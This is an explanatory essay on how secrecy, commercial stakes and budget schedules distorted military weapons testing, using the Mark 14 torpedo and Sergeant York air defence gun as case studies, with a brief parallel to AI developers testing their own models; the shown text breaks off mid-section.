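# How secrecy and political stakes distort tests of autonomous weapons, and what this means for AI safety evaluations

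## How weapons are tested and what can distort a test

Armed forces test a weapon to find out whether it works before they buy thousands of copies and send soldiers out with them. Testers count how often the weapon works and report the count to a senior official, who decides whether to build more, redesign it or stop. These testers often have a stake in the result. Much of the evidence is also secret, so few others can check it.

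Both difficulties are greater for autonomous weapons. In the broad sense, a weapon is autonomous if it senses, tracks or identifies targets, or fires, without a person doing each step. Narrower definitions include only machines that choose their own targets. The broad sense includes much older devices, such as a torpedo whose fuse fires when it senses a steel hull, a gun that a computer aims, and a missile that homes with its own radar. A rifleman who sees the shots going left can aim right, but nobody can correct a torpedo's fuse in the last metre of its run, so trust in the fuse depends on its trial record. Companies that test their own frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for safety face a related problem.

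### From the contractor's workshop to the production decision

A small, hypothetical interceptor drone for the US Army can serve as an example. After a soldier launches it, the drone uses its camera and computer to find an approaching enemy drone, chase it and ram it. American procedure is the easiest to follow because the law is public and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, the General Accounting Office until 2004) audits weapon programs for Congress and publishes many of its findings.

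The contractor, the company paid to develop the interceptor, first tests the parts separately, with the camera on a bench and the motor in a wind tunnel. Its own engineers run these tests and see the data first. The program office, the military office that manages the development and purchase of this one weapon, pays for the work. Its superiors judge it by the weapon's progress.

Next, developmental tests check under controlled conditions whether the system meets its technical specifications, for instance whether the camera can detect a drone one metre across at two kilometres. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) says that both contractors and government engineers do this testing. GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986) explained that the body responsible for developing the weapon normally runs or manages the government's share. The first people to see those results are therefore people who want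 the interceptor to succeed.

An operational test checks whether the system works in realistic combat conditions when ordinary troops use it. For the interceptor, that means testing it in the rain, with tired soldiers who learned to use it last month, against an opposing crew with a jammer. An Army test agency outside the command developing the weapon runs the test. The Pentagon test office (formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) must approve the plan in writing, and later gives its own opinion on whether the test was adequate and the weapon effective. Congress created the office in 1983 after what GAO described as reports of conflicts of interest.

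*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, sets several safeguards for operational tests. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in support jobs they would also do in war, and the contractor may not help set the criteria for judging it. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. Congress must receive the test office's report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it, before the Pentagon decides to produce more than a small first batch.

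The same statute also requires the weapon program to pay for the test from its own budget. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) warns that program staff prefer to spend on development, and that a program in serious trouble may have the smallest test budget of all because it has spent the money on repairs.

After the test reports are submitted, a senior Pentagon official decides whether to approve full production. Outright cancellation is rare. The panel knew of only four major systems in the previous twelve years that many observers thought were cancelled in large part because they failed operational testing. The panel also ranked the parties by how much information they have and how well they can interpret it. The Pentagon test office, whose job is to judge the weapon independently, came fourth, after program staff, the contractor and Pentagon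 management. Legislators, the news media and the public followed, in that order.

### Secrecy, profit and the budget calendar

Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. A milder category, controlled unclassified information, covers material that is not secret but that officials are not allowed to release to the public. Both restrictions leave the data unchanged but reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake. An outside physicist cannot recheck a test's hit count, and a sceptical member of Congress may be told only that seeing the secret data would remove the doubt. The study *Security Classification of Information* describes this claim to inside knowledge as far too easy for officials to make.

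Contractors have a plainer interest in production, which brings profits and keeps jobs. In 1986 GAO used the term "production imperative" for the belief that a weapon must go into production whether or not it is ready. The contractor has the most influence early on, when it produces the first data and knows best where the weak spots are. Its influence can return at the end. Army decision-makers complained to GAO that their test reports were fragmentary and unconvincing, and GAO found that, lacking anything better, they relied on figures from project managers and other advocates of the weapon.

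Program officials and politicians need good news by a deadline. Managers, in the National Research Council panel's deliberately simplified account, win promotion by getting the weapon to its next milestone, and legislators watch employment in their districts. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000) traced the effect on testing. An approved weapon program must compete for money in every budget cycle, so test results are used to judge whether it deserves more, and managers gain by postponing the hard tests and saying little about the others. Delay also lets sponsors claim the full promised performance for an interceptor until tests show what it can do.

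In the 1990s, for example, the Pentagon gave the DarkStar program two years and $106 million to demonstrate that its unmanned reconnaissance aircraft was useful. Managers told GAO that under these limits they had overruled the test staff. The contractor skipped various subsystem tests on the grounds that it was using off-the-shelf parts. After the first flight, the testers warned that the aircraft might not be stable, but the managers kept to the schedule. DarkStar crashed during its initial flight tests. The Pentagon spent twice the planned time and money on redesign and retesting, then cancelled the program. GAO proposed that the Pentagon stop scheduling major tests in the same budget year as major funding decisions. The Pentagon objected that this would delay weapons and raise costs, and GAO dropped the wording.

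A financial stake does not by itself corrupt testing. GAO compared the weapon programs with companies such as Boeing and Intel, which pushed their testers to find faults early even though they had a great deal to lose. A flaw in Intel's original Pentium processor had cost about $500 million in replacements. These companies commit to a product's whole development at the start, so one bad result does not threaten its funding, and a fault that slips through loses them customers. GAO picked firms with a reputation for quality, so the comparison favors industry, but it still plausibly suggests that testing suffers when reporting a failure hurts the person who reports it. Testers can also be at fault. One program manager told GAO that a test team insisted on testing to requirements the customer had already backed away from, because the regulations supported doing so.

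### Five places where a result can bend

Suppose the Army flies the imaginary interceptor 20 times against target drones, and the range log reads as follows.

| Conditions | Flights | Target destroyed | Close pass, target flies on | Flight aborted | Clear miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight, no jamming | 12 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dusk, rain or jamming | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 20 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

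If every flight counts and only a destroyed target is a success, the interceptor's success rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. A program office that prefers to report 90% can do so without falsifying any test records.

Planners choose the test conditions months before anyone flies. At the rates in the log, 20 flights in clear daylight would have destroyed about 12 targets, and 20 in dusk, rain or jamming about 5. The 45% therefore also depends on the planners' mix of twelve easy flights and eight hard ones. In 1986, GAO reviewed 63 reports on weapon testing and found 32 cases of unrealistic conditions, more than of any other fault in the tests themselves. In 2000, GAO reported that the developers of SLAM-ER, a Navy missile for precision strikes on land targets, had run over 6,000 tests, but that the tests of the complete missile were unrealistic enough to mask some of its limits, and it failed when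 the Navy used it in realistic conditions.

A test's result also depends on the success criterion, the rule for what counts as success. Ideally, the testers set it beforehand. Suppose the interceptor is required only to "defeat" its target. The program office argues that a close pass should count because a later model will carry a small explosive charge. Counting close passes raises the score to 11 out of 20, or 55%. Such vagueness is fairly common. GAO's 1986 review found 25 cases of test objectives, criteria or plans that were unclear, incomplete or missing. The Navy began the operational test of its F/A-18 fighter without setting a standard for the aircraft's range on an attack mission.

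Data selection determines which flights are counted. The office now labels the eight hard flights "exploratory" and moves them to an annex, which leaves 9 successes in 12, or 75%. The annex may be accurate, but it may also be classified at a higher level than the summary.

Scoring classifies each event as a success, a failure or neither. In American practice, according to the National Research Council panel, a scoring conference of six to eight people, including testers, evaluators and representatives of the program manager, reviews possible failures and decides which to exclude. Some exclusions are fair. If a target drone crashes on its own, that is not evidence about the interceptor. But suppose one of the two aborted flights ended because a soldier pressed the wrong switch, and the other because of a flat battery. If the conference rules both "no test", the score becomes 9 out of 10, or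 90%. An operational test is largely meant to show what happens when ordinary soldiers use the weapon, so at least the first ruling discards information the Army needed.

Finally, the wording of the summary can mislead. "The interceptor defeated 90% of targets" can be true of just ten flights in good weather under a generous rule, and busy officials may read nothing else. Reports on two Army systems, neither of them autonomous, failed to convey serious problems. GAO found in 1986 that the test report on a rocket launcher's ammunition trailer called its performance unsatisfactory but did not make clear that the trailer tipped over at normal speeds with a full load. In 1979 the Army's test agency judged the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, unsuitable for issue unless engineers fixed its night sight. The papers that reached key decision-makers for the 1980 production decision did not indicate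 that the sight seriously degraded the vehicle.

Tests are easier to distort when they include few flights. Each flight counts for five percentage points in a series of 20, and ten in a series of ten. The National Research Council panel considered a missile that should come within lethal range 80% of the time and asked how many firings it would take to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence. The standard formula gives 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or 174 firings, which falls to 148 if the whole purchase is 1,000 missiles. No army will fire about 15% of its stock to measure a success rate, so even scrupulous testers must rely on judgement, and it matters a good deal who does the judging.

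### Secrecy as protection and as cover

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy shields weak technical decisions from correction. He separated ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Correcting a cherished error takes a fight. In open science, the fight happens in journals and at meetings, where outsiders can join in. In a classified project, it becomes a political battle in technical language, and the stronger side wins. Without outside critics to answer, managers can choose a design based on whether it sends money to Ohio or Texas, or refuse to admit a weakness because doing so may cost the project its budget.

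Kantrowitz accepted that submarine positions and decoy designs should stay secret, and that secrecy can work well for a short time in an emergency, before people learn to use it for their own advancement. Kantrowitz proposed a modest remedy, which was to fund open research on the underlying science, separate from the classified program, so that the public has some basis for judging official claims. The evidence is thin. Besides general reasoning, the essay develops one example, from cryptography, where the US National Security Agency objected that a handful of mathematicians working in the open might expose weaknesses in codes. This suggests that small open groups can find things that large secret ones miss, but it doesn't show that secret projects usually make worse decisions.

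There is a case for keeping test reports secret, because an enemy who read an honest report on the interceptor would learn to attack at dusk with a jammer running. The more thorough the testers were, the more useful their report would be to the enemy. A US executive order of 1982, which Kantrowitz quotes, forbade officials to classify information in order to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. But the interceptor's blindness at dusk is both an embarrassment and a real military secret, and no rule about motives can separate the two. The number of flights, the date on which the testers fixed the success criterion and the membership of the scoring conference are easier to release, because they would help a critic far more than an enemy.

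*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) offers a different defence of secrecy. Most research links innovation with openness, yet secretive bodies such as the CIA have produced radical inventions. Joseph and Poznansky explain this with a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager. In an open agency, the manager refuses even a pilot study of a risky idea for fear of blame, whereas in a secretive one the researcher can run the pilot quietly, at greater personal risk, and reveal it only if it works. The manager prefers not to check, even if checking takes no effort, because it would mean having to refuse the pilot. Their examples are CORONA, the early American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control.

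Their argument answers only part of Kantrowitz's, because it concerns the first trials of an unpopular idea, when little money is at stake and nobody has yet promised a working weapon. By the time the Army is deciding whether to buy ten thousand interceptors, the reasons the manager had for not looking have also become reasons to avoid hearing about the jamming flights.

### The cases nobody found

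Everything known about distorted tests comes from cases that were exposed when a weapon failed in front of witnesses in a war, an auditor obtained the raw data, or an insider talked. A distorted test of a weapon that never saw combat, or whose files are still classified, leaves no public record.

The known cases are therefore a sample biased in two directions. Sound tests seldom attract an inquiry, so the sample makes testing look worse than it is. It also makes the safeguards look better than they are, because it includes only cases where the truth eventually came out. GAO's 1986 figures came from reports chosen because they dealt with problems in operational testing, so 32 cases of unrealistic conditions in 63 reports cannot mean that half of all weapon tests were unrealistic. Case histories are better evidence of how a result was distorted, and of who noticed, than of how often this happens.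 They also come disproportionately from the United States, which has auditors who publish and a legislature that holds hearings. A state with neither may run worse tests without any public scandal.

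## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1926–1943

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo. After launch, the torpedo ran without further input from the crew. A gyroscope kept it on course, and a water-pressure sensor adjusted its rudders to hold the chosen depth. It carried about a quarter of a ton of explosive in its nose and, at its fast setting, ran 4,500 yards (about four kilometres) at 46 knots.

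The fuse, called the Mark 6 exploder, could set off the warhead either magnetically or on impact. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and as the torpedo entered the distorted region, the changing field produced a small voltage in a coil. Vacuum tubes amplified the voltage, which released a firing pin. The designers wanted the warhead to explode a few feet below the keel, because a warship has no armour there and one explosion can break the keel. If the torpedo struck the ship's side instead, the shock released the same pin.

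The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for torpedoes, and its station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested them. Newport had a monopoly from 1923, according to a history published by the Naval Submarine League, and nobody outside the bureau had the job of checking its results. Much of the evidence against the bureau comes from its own official history, Rowland and Boyd's *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, which includes a frank chapter called "Torpedoes."

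### Two live shots

Newport began work on the magnetic exploder in 1922 and tested it in May 1926 on an obsolete submarine, the L-8. In the official account, the first shot sank the hulk. In a Smithsonian curator's account, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the first torpedo passed under the target without exploding and the second broke it in two. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, which partly defends the bureau, also counts two shots and one success, and describes official photographs of both. The bureau's historians therefore seem to have left out the failure. One success in two shots is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 99%.

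The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target before the war. A torpedo cost about $10,000, nearly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and target ships were scarce. The chief of naval operations once offered an old destroyer, but he forbade a live warhead and wanted the bureau to pay for raising the ship if it sank. The bureau declined. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) mentions a secret trial at the equator in the early 1930s that tried to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis*, but those torpedoes also had practice heads. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy replaced the magnetic sensor with an upward-looking camera in the pre-war trials and counted a shot as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship, whether or not the warhead would have exploded.

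The bureau hid the magnetic exploder from its own fleet because it feared foreign navies would redesign their hulls or find a countermeasure. It issued a dummy, the Mark 5, identical except that it lacked the magnetic feature. It wrote a service manual but locked it in a safe instead of printing it. Even the people working on the mechanism had only a vague idea of its purpose. Britain, Germany and Italy developed their own magnetic exploders before the war.

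The only outside inspection came in 1939, after Newport reported that exploders were going off early for no known reason. The bureau sent a physicist, who found four causes in about a week. According to *Torpedoes*, the physicist also told the bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. In the summer of 1941 its new chief, Admiral William Blandy, finally let selected officers train on the exploder and issued a limited number to the fleet, only months before crews had to use it in battle.

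### Running too deep

The first fault discovered was in the depth control, which was not secret. A torpedo's depth gear measures depth by water pressure, but water flowing past a moving torpedo changes the pressure on its surface. The effect grows with the square of the speed. According to the Naval Submarine League's figures, the extra pressure at the nose of a torpedo running at 45 knots equals that of 88 feet of water. Along the tapering tail, the pressure falls below its still-water value. If the reading there is low by a tenth of those 88 feet, the gear steers the torpedo about nine feet too deep.

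Newport had moved the pressure sensor to the tail, where it read low, so the torpedo ran too deep. Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the practice head, but the recorder also measured pressure and read low by almost the same amount. It therefore showed the torpedo at the set depth. The error arises only when water is flowing past, so lowering the recorder into a tank of still water would not have exposed it. Practice heads were also lighter than real warheads, to which the bureau kept adding explosive, so torpedoes ran even deeper in combat. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, and the holes showed the true depth. When the nets and the recorder disagreed, Newport discounted the nets, which never hung quite straight.

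In fleet practice, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target, to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far under they went. The fleet still had a few warnings. In 1938, off California, half of a destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads after hitting the bottom, 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the bureau did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring.

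By then captains were returning from patrol and reporting that well-aimed torpedoes had passed under their targets. The bureau blamed the captains. One of them, James Coe of USS *Skipjack*, complained in a patrol report that an 8,500-mile voyage into enemy waters was a poor way to learn what a torpedo station could find out any morning. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the American submarines in Western Australia, decided to test the torpedoes himself. *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (Trotter, 2017) dates the test to 20 and 21 June 1942, when *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through a fishing net strung across Frenchman Bay, near Albany.

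Lockwood's staff had filled the practice head with a calcium chloride solution so that it weighed exactly as much as a warhead, according to HistoryNet. The first torpedo, set for 10 feet, cut the net at 25. The other two ran eight and eleven feet too deep, so the average error for the three was about eleven feet. The bureau rejected the result, arguing that the torpedoes had not been properly trimmed, or balanced in the water. The objection was reasonable in principle, since trim affects depth. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, from the Council of American Ambassadors, reports that Lockwood altered the practice heads to meet the objection and repeated the test. On 18 July USS *Saury* fired five more torpedoes at a net, and all ran deep.

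The bureau did not accept that the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep until 1 August 1942, after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, had intervened. By the time Lockwood ran his first test, which used three torpedoes and a net, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production.

### Exploding too early

After the depth was corrected, more torpedoes reached their targets, but many others exploded early. When torpedoes had been running far below the hull, the magnetic exploder often had nothing to detect, so people could blame its failure to fire on depth. A torpedo at the right depth entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and a badly adjusted exploder could fire as much as 50 feet short of the ship, which looked much like a hit through a periscope.

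The device's performance also depended on its location. It responded to how fast the horizontal part of the magnetic field changed, and that change is sharpest where the earth's field points steeply downward, as it does at Newport. Near the equator, the field is almost horizontal. Submarines were now fighting in waters where an exploder that worked at Newport might fire at the wrong moment or not at all.

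Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early. The bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. Those reports were poor evidence because a captain who mistook an early explosion for a hit would have reported a hit. Orders to use the magnetic feature made the records even less reliable. The captain of USS *Sargo* had switched it off on the submarine's first war patrol and got into considerable trouble. Cox reports that other captains switched it off quietly and exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

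The bureau did respond this time, but it tried to save the device. It blamed faulty generator brushes, ordered a redesign with batteries, and proposed that the torpedo run 700 yards before arming instead of 450. The Pacific commanders found the longer distance unacceptable. On 9 April 1943 USS *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and seven went off too soon. Lockwood, who by now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, took captains' reports and decoded Japanese radio messages describing early explosions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander. Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature switched off on 24 June 1943. (*Torpedoes* gives 24 July, but the U.S. Naval Institute, the Naval Submarine League and Cox all give June.)

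Submarines in the Southwest Pacific kept using the magnetic exploder for about six more months. Their commander, Ralph Christie, had run the exploder project at Newport as a young officer. According to the official history, he kept it in use because he feared the idea would die if everyone abandoned it, not because he was satisfied with the device. Whatever his motive, an officer with a personal stake in the invention was deciding whether crews had to rely on it.

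### The pin that jammed

Crews now depended on the contact mechanism, and torpedoes began to hit ships without exploding. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's line of travel. When a torpedo struck a hull squarely, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides or bent them, so the pin struck the cap too weakly or missed it. The same mechanism had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46 knots the forces were almost twice as great. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but later increases in speed cancelled the gain.

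Premature explosions had hidden the fault, since a torpedo that explodes before reaching the ship never tests its contact pin. Reassuring statistics also hid it, such as a mid-1943 report from the Pacific submarine command that listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. *Torpedoes* concedes that such reports were inaccurate, but points out that the submariners supplied them and that the good figures kept the bureau confident in the weapon.

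Much better evidence came from USS *Tinosa* on 24 July 1943. Its captain, Dan Daspit, attacked *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons, and the first salvo of four torpedoes produced two explosions and stopped the ship. The Submarine Force Museum used the patrol report to reconstruct what happened next. Daspit kept firing at the motionless tanker, and the last nine torpedoes all hit but failed to explode. One bounced off and leapt out of the water. After firing fifteen torpedoes, Daspit kept the sixteenth for the experts at Pearl Harbor, who found nothing wrong with it.

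*Tinosa*'s attack was in effect the live-fire trial that the Navy had avoided for years, but it could not show why the torpedoes failed. At the end of August, Lockwood's staff fired three torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff. Two exploded, and the team took the dud apart, at some risk, and found the bent guides. They then dropped warheads filled with sand instead of explosive onto steel plates. When the warheads landed squarely, about seven in ten exploders failed. The official history gives the drop as 900 feet, which must be a misprint for 90. A warhead dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed, while one dropped from 900 feet would land at roughly 140.

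The torpedo was most likely to fail when it hit a ship squarely, so Lockwood told captains to aim for glancing hits until the workshops had a fix. The workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing-pin parts out of aluminium. The bureau had reached the same diagnosis by firing at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. It preferred a stronger spring but then adopted both changes. By October 1943 the exploder was reliable as a contact fuse.

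### Secrecy, money and pride

Secrecy did the most harm to testing of the magnetic exploder. The fleet's practice torpedoes already ran under their targets, so crews with working exploders could have tested the device many times in different waters at little extra cost. Secrecy explains much less about the other faults. Any torpedo officer could know about the depth gear, yet the older Mark 10 torpedo ran four feet too deep for more than 25 years before anyone corrected for it. The fleet also had access to the contact pin, which was in its dummy exploder.

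Thrift better explains the failure to find these two faults, because finding one required measuring depth accurately and finding the other required destroying some torpedoes against something hard. It is a weaker excuse for the magnetic exploder, which suffered less from budget cuts than most of the bureau's work. Thrift hardly excuses the failures after December 1941, when torpedoes were scarce but captains were already firing them by the hundred with little result.

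The remaining explanation is the bureau's faith in its own work. Rowland and Boyd insist, fairly, that the bureau was not trying to cover up past errors and that the evidence from the fleet was often contradictory. But the bureau repeatedly examined the evidence against the torpedo more strictly than the evidence for it. It trusted a recorder's readings over the results of net tests, and it faulted the trim of Lockwood's torpedoes after its own years of testing with practice heads of the wrong weight. *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study of patrol reports and official letters, goes further and argues from the sociology of science that the denial was inevitable. That may explain the first refusal, but it is harder to believe of the later ones, since the bureau found the ten-foot error within weeks once King insisted.

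Other secret projects of the time avoided this isolation. The Naval Research Laboratory shared its early radar work with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937, and the Bureau of Ordnance itself brought in three companies to help develop its secret gunnery computers. Japan's navy guarded its oxygen-driven torpedo so closely that most sailors on the ships carrying it did not know what was in the tank, but it also fired the torpedo repeatedly at real target ships, and the weapon worked. Germany's navy, however, went to war with torpedoes that had almost the same faults as the American ones, and court-martialled four senior officers for it.

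In 1943 Admiral Blandy told Newport that much of its current work should have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget, and that the failure discredited both the station and the bureau. He ordered that from then on the bureau adopt no torpedo device until it had passed a test as close to battle conditions as possible.

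## The Sergeant York air defence gun, 1977–1985

In May 1982, the US Army began buying an anti-aircraft gun that nobody had tested in conditions resembling battle. The Army named it the Sergeant York, after an American sharpshooter of the First World War, but many people called it DIVAD, short for "division air defense". It was meant to travel with tanks and protect them from aircraft, especially Soviet helicopters that could rise from behind a hill, launch a missile and drop out of sight.

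The gun had a crew of three and two 40 mm cannon in a large turret on an old tank chassis. One radar searched the sky and another tracked the chosen target. A computer calculated where the aircraft would be when the shells arrived and aimed the cannon there. According to Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All*, the Army expected the system to track up to 48 objects, identify the hostile ones and engage the closest first. The crew would do little more than switch it on and fire when the computer signalled. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion to replace a simpler 20 mm gun called the Vulcan.

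The program's managers knew that the gun could miss an aircraft that turned after it fired. A shell takes time to reach its target, and a pilot who turns during that time will not be where the computer predicted. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the program, conceded this to *Washington Monthly*, whose 1984 article *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* is hostile and relies heavily on unnamed officials. One of Maloney's aides said the Army had determined that Soviet aircraft would not take evasive action.

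### Buying by the calendar

The Army started the program in February 1977 and wanted the first unit ready for combat in about six and a half years. Seven other large Army weapons took almost twelve years on average. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) gives the fullest account of how the Army tried to save the time. Two contractors, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, had 29 months to build competing prototypes. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade 43 others against cost. Ford, for example, left out night vision. Army officials visited each company for only two days every quarter and otherwise relied on the contractors' own reports.

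Only a few officials saw this information, mostly for commercial reasons. The Army wanted to keep each company's ideas from the other and to reduce the risk that the loser would challenge the award. This restriction had much the same effect as classification. GAO concluded that senior Army officers, the Defense Secretary's staff and Congress had little chance to examine the program critically while it was still easy to change. In May 1978 the project manager warned that the Army might not have enough information to justify its budget requests. The lack of data later contributed to the loss of funding for the first year's guns, which set back the production decision by 18 months.

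The Army knew the plan was risky and thought it had compensated by insisting on proven parts. The chassis came from the M48 tank, the radar from the F-16 fighter and the cannon from the Swedish company Bofors. But these parts had not been designed to work together, and combining them proved harder than expected. The prototypes that arrived in 1980 were so immature that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration. In the firing competition that followed, Washington Monthly reports, Ford's gun scored nine hits to General Dynamics' 19, all against drones that did not manoeuvre. The Army chose Ford. GAO did not dispute the choice but thought the Army might have done better to develop both guns further first.

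The May 1981 contract gave the Army options to buy 50, 96 and then 130 guns at prices fixed in advance. The options came due a year apart, starting in May 1982, whether or not the gun had passed any tests. An official who wanted to wait for better evidence therefore had to explain why the Army should give up a good price. The first two options covered 146 guns, at a target price of about $789 million.

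Before the first deadline, the Army ran a short test to check whether Ford had fixed the faults found in the competition. Ford had not fixed all of them, but the Army bought the 50 guns. The Pentagon's Inspector General later told the Senate that the Army had released the full operational results only after this decision, and had presented the developmental results selectively. A seven-month test of reliability and durability followed. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready, the Army's test agencies declared it unfit for testing and gave up. Pentagon officials said that parts of it were almost worn out from earlier tests. In January 1983 GAO recommended a formal assessment before the Army used its second option. The Pentagon refused, saying that the Army assessed the gun continuously. The Army then bought another 96.

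Some of the people involved had personal or local interests in the gun. According to Washington Monthly, the highest-ranking Army official at the May 1982 production review was James Ambrose, who had previously overseen the gun's development as a vice president of Ford Aerospace. When a Florida congressman tried to cancel the program in June 1983, four House members defended it at length. They represented the district where Ford assembled the gun, the Baltimore suburbs near the radar factory, the Alabama town that supplied the chassis, and El Paso, where the Army planned to base the gun.

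Early production of this kind was common. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) covered five weapons whose development and production overlapped, including the F/A-18 fighter and the B-1B bomber. All five had entered production without enough operational testing. The Navy's test agency had predicted in 1976 that the F/A-18 program would go ahead whether or not anyone had tested the aircraft properly.

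A fast schedule can work. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a truck-sized rocket launcher, under a similar plan and had it in service after about six years. GAO noted that the launcher was much simpler than the Sergeant York because it did not have to find or follow moving targets. The Army also scheduled another operational test of the launcher before full production, whereas the original plan for the gun put that test afterwards. Fixed prices did keep the gun's costs under control, which was unusual at the time.

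### The reflectors and the fan

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. By then senior Pentagon officials had lost patience. They blocked the third purchase until the Army had solid results, and they ordered a more realistic test, which the Army held at Fort Bliss, Texas, that July. This test led to the best-known accusation against the program.

According to Washington Monthly, the Army fitted the target, a drone helicopter, with a lens that strengthened its radar echo by focusing the beam and reflecting it back. The gun still could not find the drone, so the Army added lenses until there were four. The gun then hit the drone, and the Army called the test a success. Army officers explained that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone and would return a stronger echo. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert replied that the lenses amplified the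 echo many times more than the difference in size required. Denny Smith, a congressman and former fighter pilot, also accused the Army of faking tests with reflectors.

The official record does not settle the matter. Two months later, Connor (1984) testified to the Senate for GAO about a five-day test with three guns, in which the contractor made repairs and helped process the data. The gun had hit moving targets, but it was unreliable, had trouble with jamming at longer distances and could not always keep up with tanks. The testimony does not mention reflectors. GAO later called the results inconclusive because the conditions were not realistic enough and there was too little data.

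The Army almost certainly used the reflectors, since it defended them. Reflectors are legitimate if they make a small drone look like the larger aircraft it represents. An outsider would need to compare the drone's echo with a Soviet helicopter's to judge whether the Army went too far, but the exact results were classified. The report that testers kept adding lenses until the gun succeeded is more damaging than the number of lenses. Testers who wanted to imitate a Soviet helicopter could have worked out the right echo before the first flight. If they added lenses in response to the gun's failures, they were adjusting the target to suit the gun. However, the evidence that they did so is one polemical article.

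The other famous story is that a Sergeant York locked on to a latrine's ventilation fan. Washington Monthly credits the story to Michael Duffy of the trade publication Defense Week, and adds that Ford officials called Duffy to ask him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. Their request suggests that something did happen. *Shooting Down a Loser*, a Los Angeles Times editorial of August 1985, cites congressional investigators as saying that Ford had programmed the sensors to look for spinning helicopter blades. It also supposes that the gun destroyed the fan, which seems to be a guess. Defense Media Network places the incident in a later round of tests, although the story was in print by November 1984.

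The explanation is technically plausible. The gun's radar detected motion, and only the blades of a hovering helicopter move. Tuning the sensors to blades was therefore a sensible way to find them rather than a trick to pass a test, but it made fans a likely source of false alarms. GAO's reports do not mention the fan, and a single incident cannot show how often the gun made such mistakes.

In September 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger removed the gun from the next year's production budget and postponed further purchases until the Army had tested it properly. According to Time magazine, Congress would release more money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded its contract specifications.

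### 163 specifications and 51 trials

The developmental test ran from December 1984 to May 1985 at three sites. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or about 87%. Army analysts considered seven of the 22 it missed particularly significant. One of the seven concerned the power and actuation subsystem, which was required to average 260 hours between failures but averaged 36. The whole gun averaged an estimated 21 hours between failures, against a required 37. Even if nothing else had broken, the subsystem's failures would have kept the gun below 37 hours.

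The 87% score counts every specification equally. One of the seven serious failures was that no sound warned the driver, whose head might be out of the hatch, when the turret was turning. Two others concerned the gun's ability to identify certain incoming objects correctly, and their details were classified. Ford's unusually generous warranty obliged the company to correct such shortfalls at no extra charge. But it covered only the 163 specifications, as measured in the developmental test, so it did not require Ford to fix a gun that met them all and still failed to protect the tanks.

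The operational test, from April to June 1985, was the first attempt to find out whether the gun could protect them. In simulated battles, without live ammunition, aircraft attacked a ground force defended by either the Sergeant York or the Vulcan. The Army counted 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989) gives 29 valid trials for the Sergeant York, so the other 22 were presumably the Vulcan's.

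While planning the test, the Army's training command had decided that the Sergeant York would count as effective if the force's losses to air attack were 27 to 36% lower than with the Vulcan. For example, if aircraft destroyed 50 of 100 vehicles defended by the Vulcan, the Sergeant York would meet the criterion by holding losses to between 32 and about 37. Because the criterion measured improvement over the Vulcan, a force could meet it while still losing a third of its vehicles.

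### Four readings of the same trials

Three Army groups evaluated the results. The first, at the Combat Developments Experimentation Center, doubted that the criterion was usable because conditions varied so much within and between trials. They preferred to count each opportunity a gun had to engage an aircraft, which gave them over 1,200 cases for the Sergeant York. They gave less weight to the trials and concluded that the gun had been ineffective.

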